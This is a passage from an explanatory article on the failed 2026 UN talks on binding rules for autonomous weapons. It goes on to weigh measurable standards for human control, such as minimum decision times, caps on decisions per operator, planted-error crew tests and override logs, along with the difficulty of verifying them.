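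The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

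Members did agree that a group of experts should develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the result, pointing out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Nakamitsu is right that a binding treaty remains possible, but the three opponents can still block it in 2028, and they include countries with some of the most advanced air defences. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference, so political agreement is the harder problem.

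### What a rule could measure

An inspector cannot measure whether something is "appropriate" or "meaningful". A more exact rule could set a minimum decision time, cap the number of systems per operator, require a set number of training hours or make crews record their overrides. These requirements are measurable, but a force could meet each one without improving anyone's judgement.

A fixed minimum decision time would be dangerous. If the rule were 20 seconds, a ship with 11 seconds to decide could not legally defend itself. The figure would work better as a dividing line, with a person's approval required whenever at least that much time remained. Suppose regulators found that well-trained crews need 20 seconds to check a track properly. The ship in the earlier example has 61 seconds against the slower missiles, so a person would have to approve the first three shots, and the gun could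 fire a fourth automatically. Against the faster missile, the gun could fire automatically at once. This would give "time-critical" and "saturation" a definite meaning. The 20 seconds should come from the best crews, because a figure based on each unit's own speed would reward slow units. The rule still would not guarantee that people used the time, since the staff of the Truman's strike group had almost five minutes and did not use them.

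A cap on vehicles per operator has the same problem as fan-out, because some vehicles need much more attention than others. A cap on decisions per operator makes more sense. In the earlier example of a swarm that reports 300 possible targets an hour, the force would need three checkers whether the reports came from ten drones or a thousand. The force could evade the rule by letting software discard more reports, so the rule would also have to cover what the software discards.

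Training hours are the easiest measure to audit and probably the least useful. The Patriot crews' rote drills would have counted towards the total. A test with planted errors, such as aircraft the computer has wrongly classified, would be better. To be 95 per cent confident that a crew misses fewer than one in ten of these errors, examiners would need to see it catch 29 in a row. That is a lot of exercises for one crew but practical in a simulator.

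Override records could show whether operators are checking the machine's recommendations. Suppose a system made 500 recommendations in exercises and examiners knew that ten were wrong. A crew that caught half the errors would override about five recommendations, and would have only about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten. A crew with no overrides would therefore almost certainly be approving everything. If the error rate were unknown, examiners could not draw that conclusion, because the machine may have been right every time. The log should also record what each person had on screen, which the Vincennes's tapes did not do for the captain and his senior officers.

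The directive provides a starting point for this, because it requires auditable technology and monitoring after a weapon enters service. It is less certain that anyone does the monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. In October 2026 it reported that officials on three of the 10 did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than the directive. But the office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts.

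International inspectors would have a harder job. They can count missiles and launchers, but a Patriot battery looks the same in semi-automatic and automatic mode. They would need its logs, which no army wants to share with a possible enemy because they show how the system performs and where it fails. A treaty could require each country to keep such records and examine its own mistakes, but other countries would mostly have to trust what it reported.
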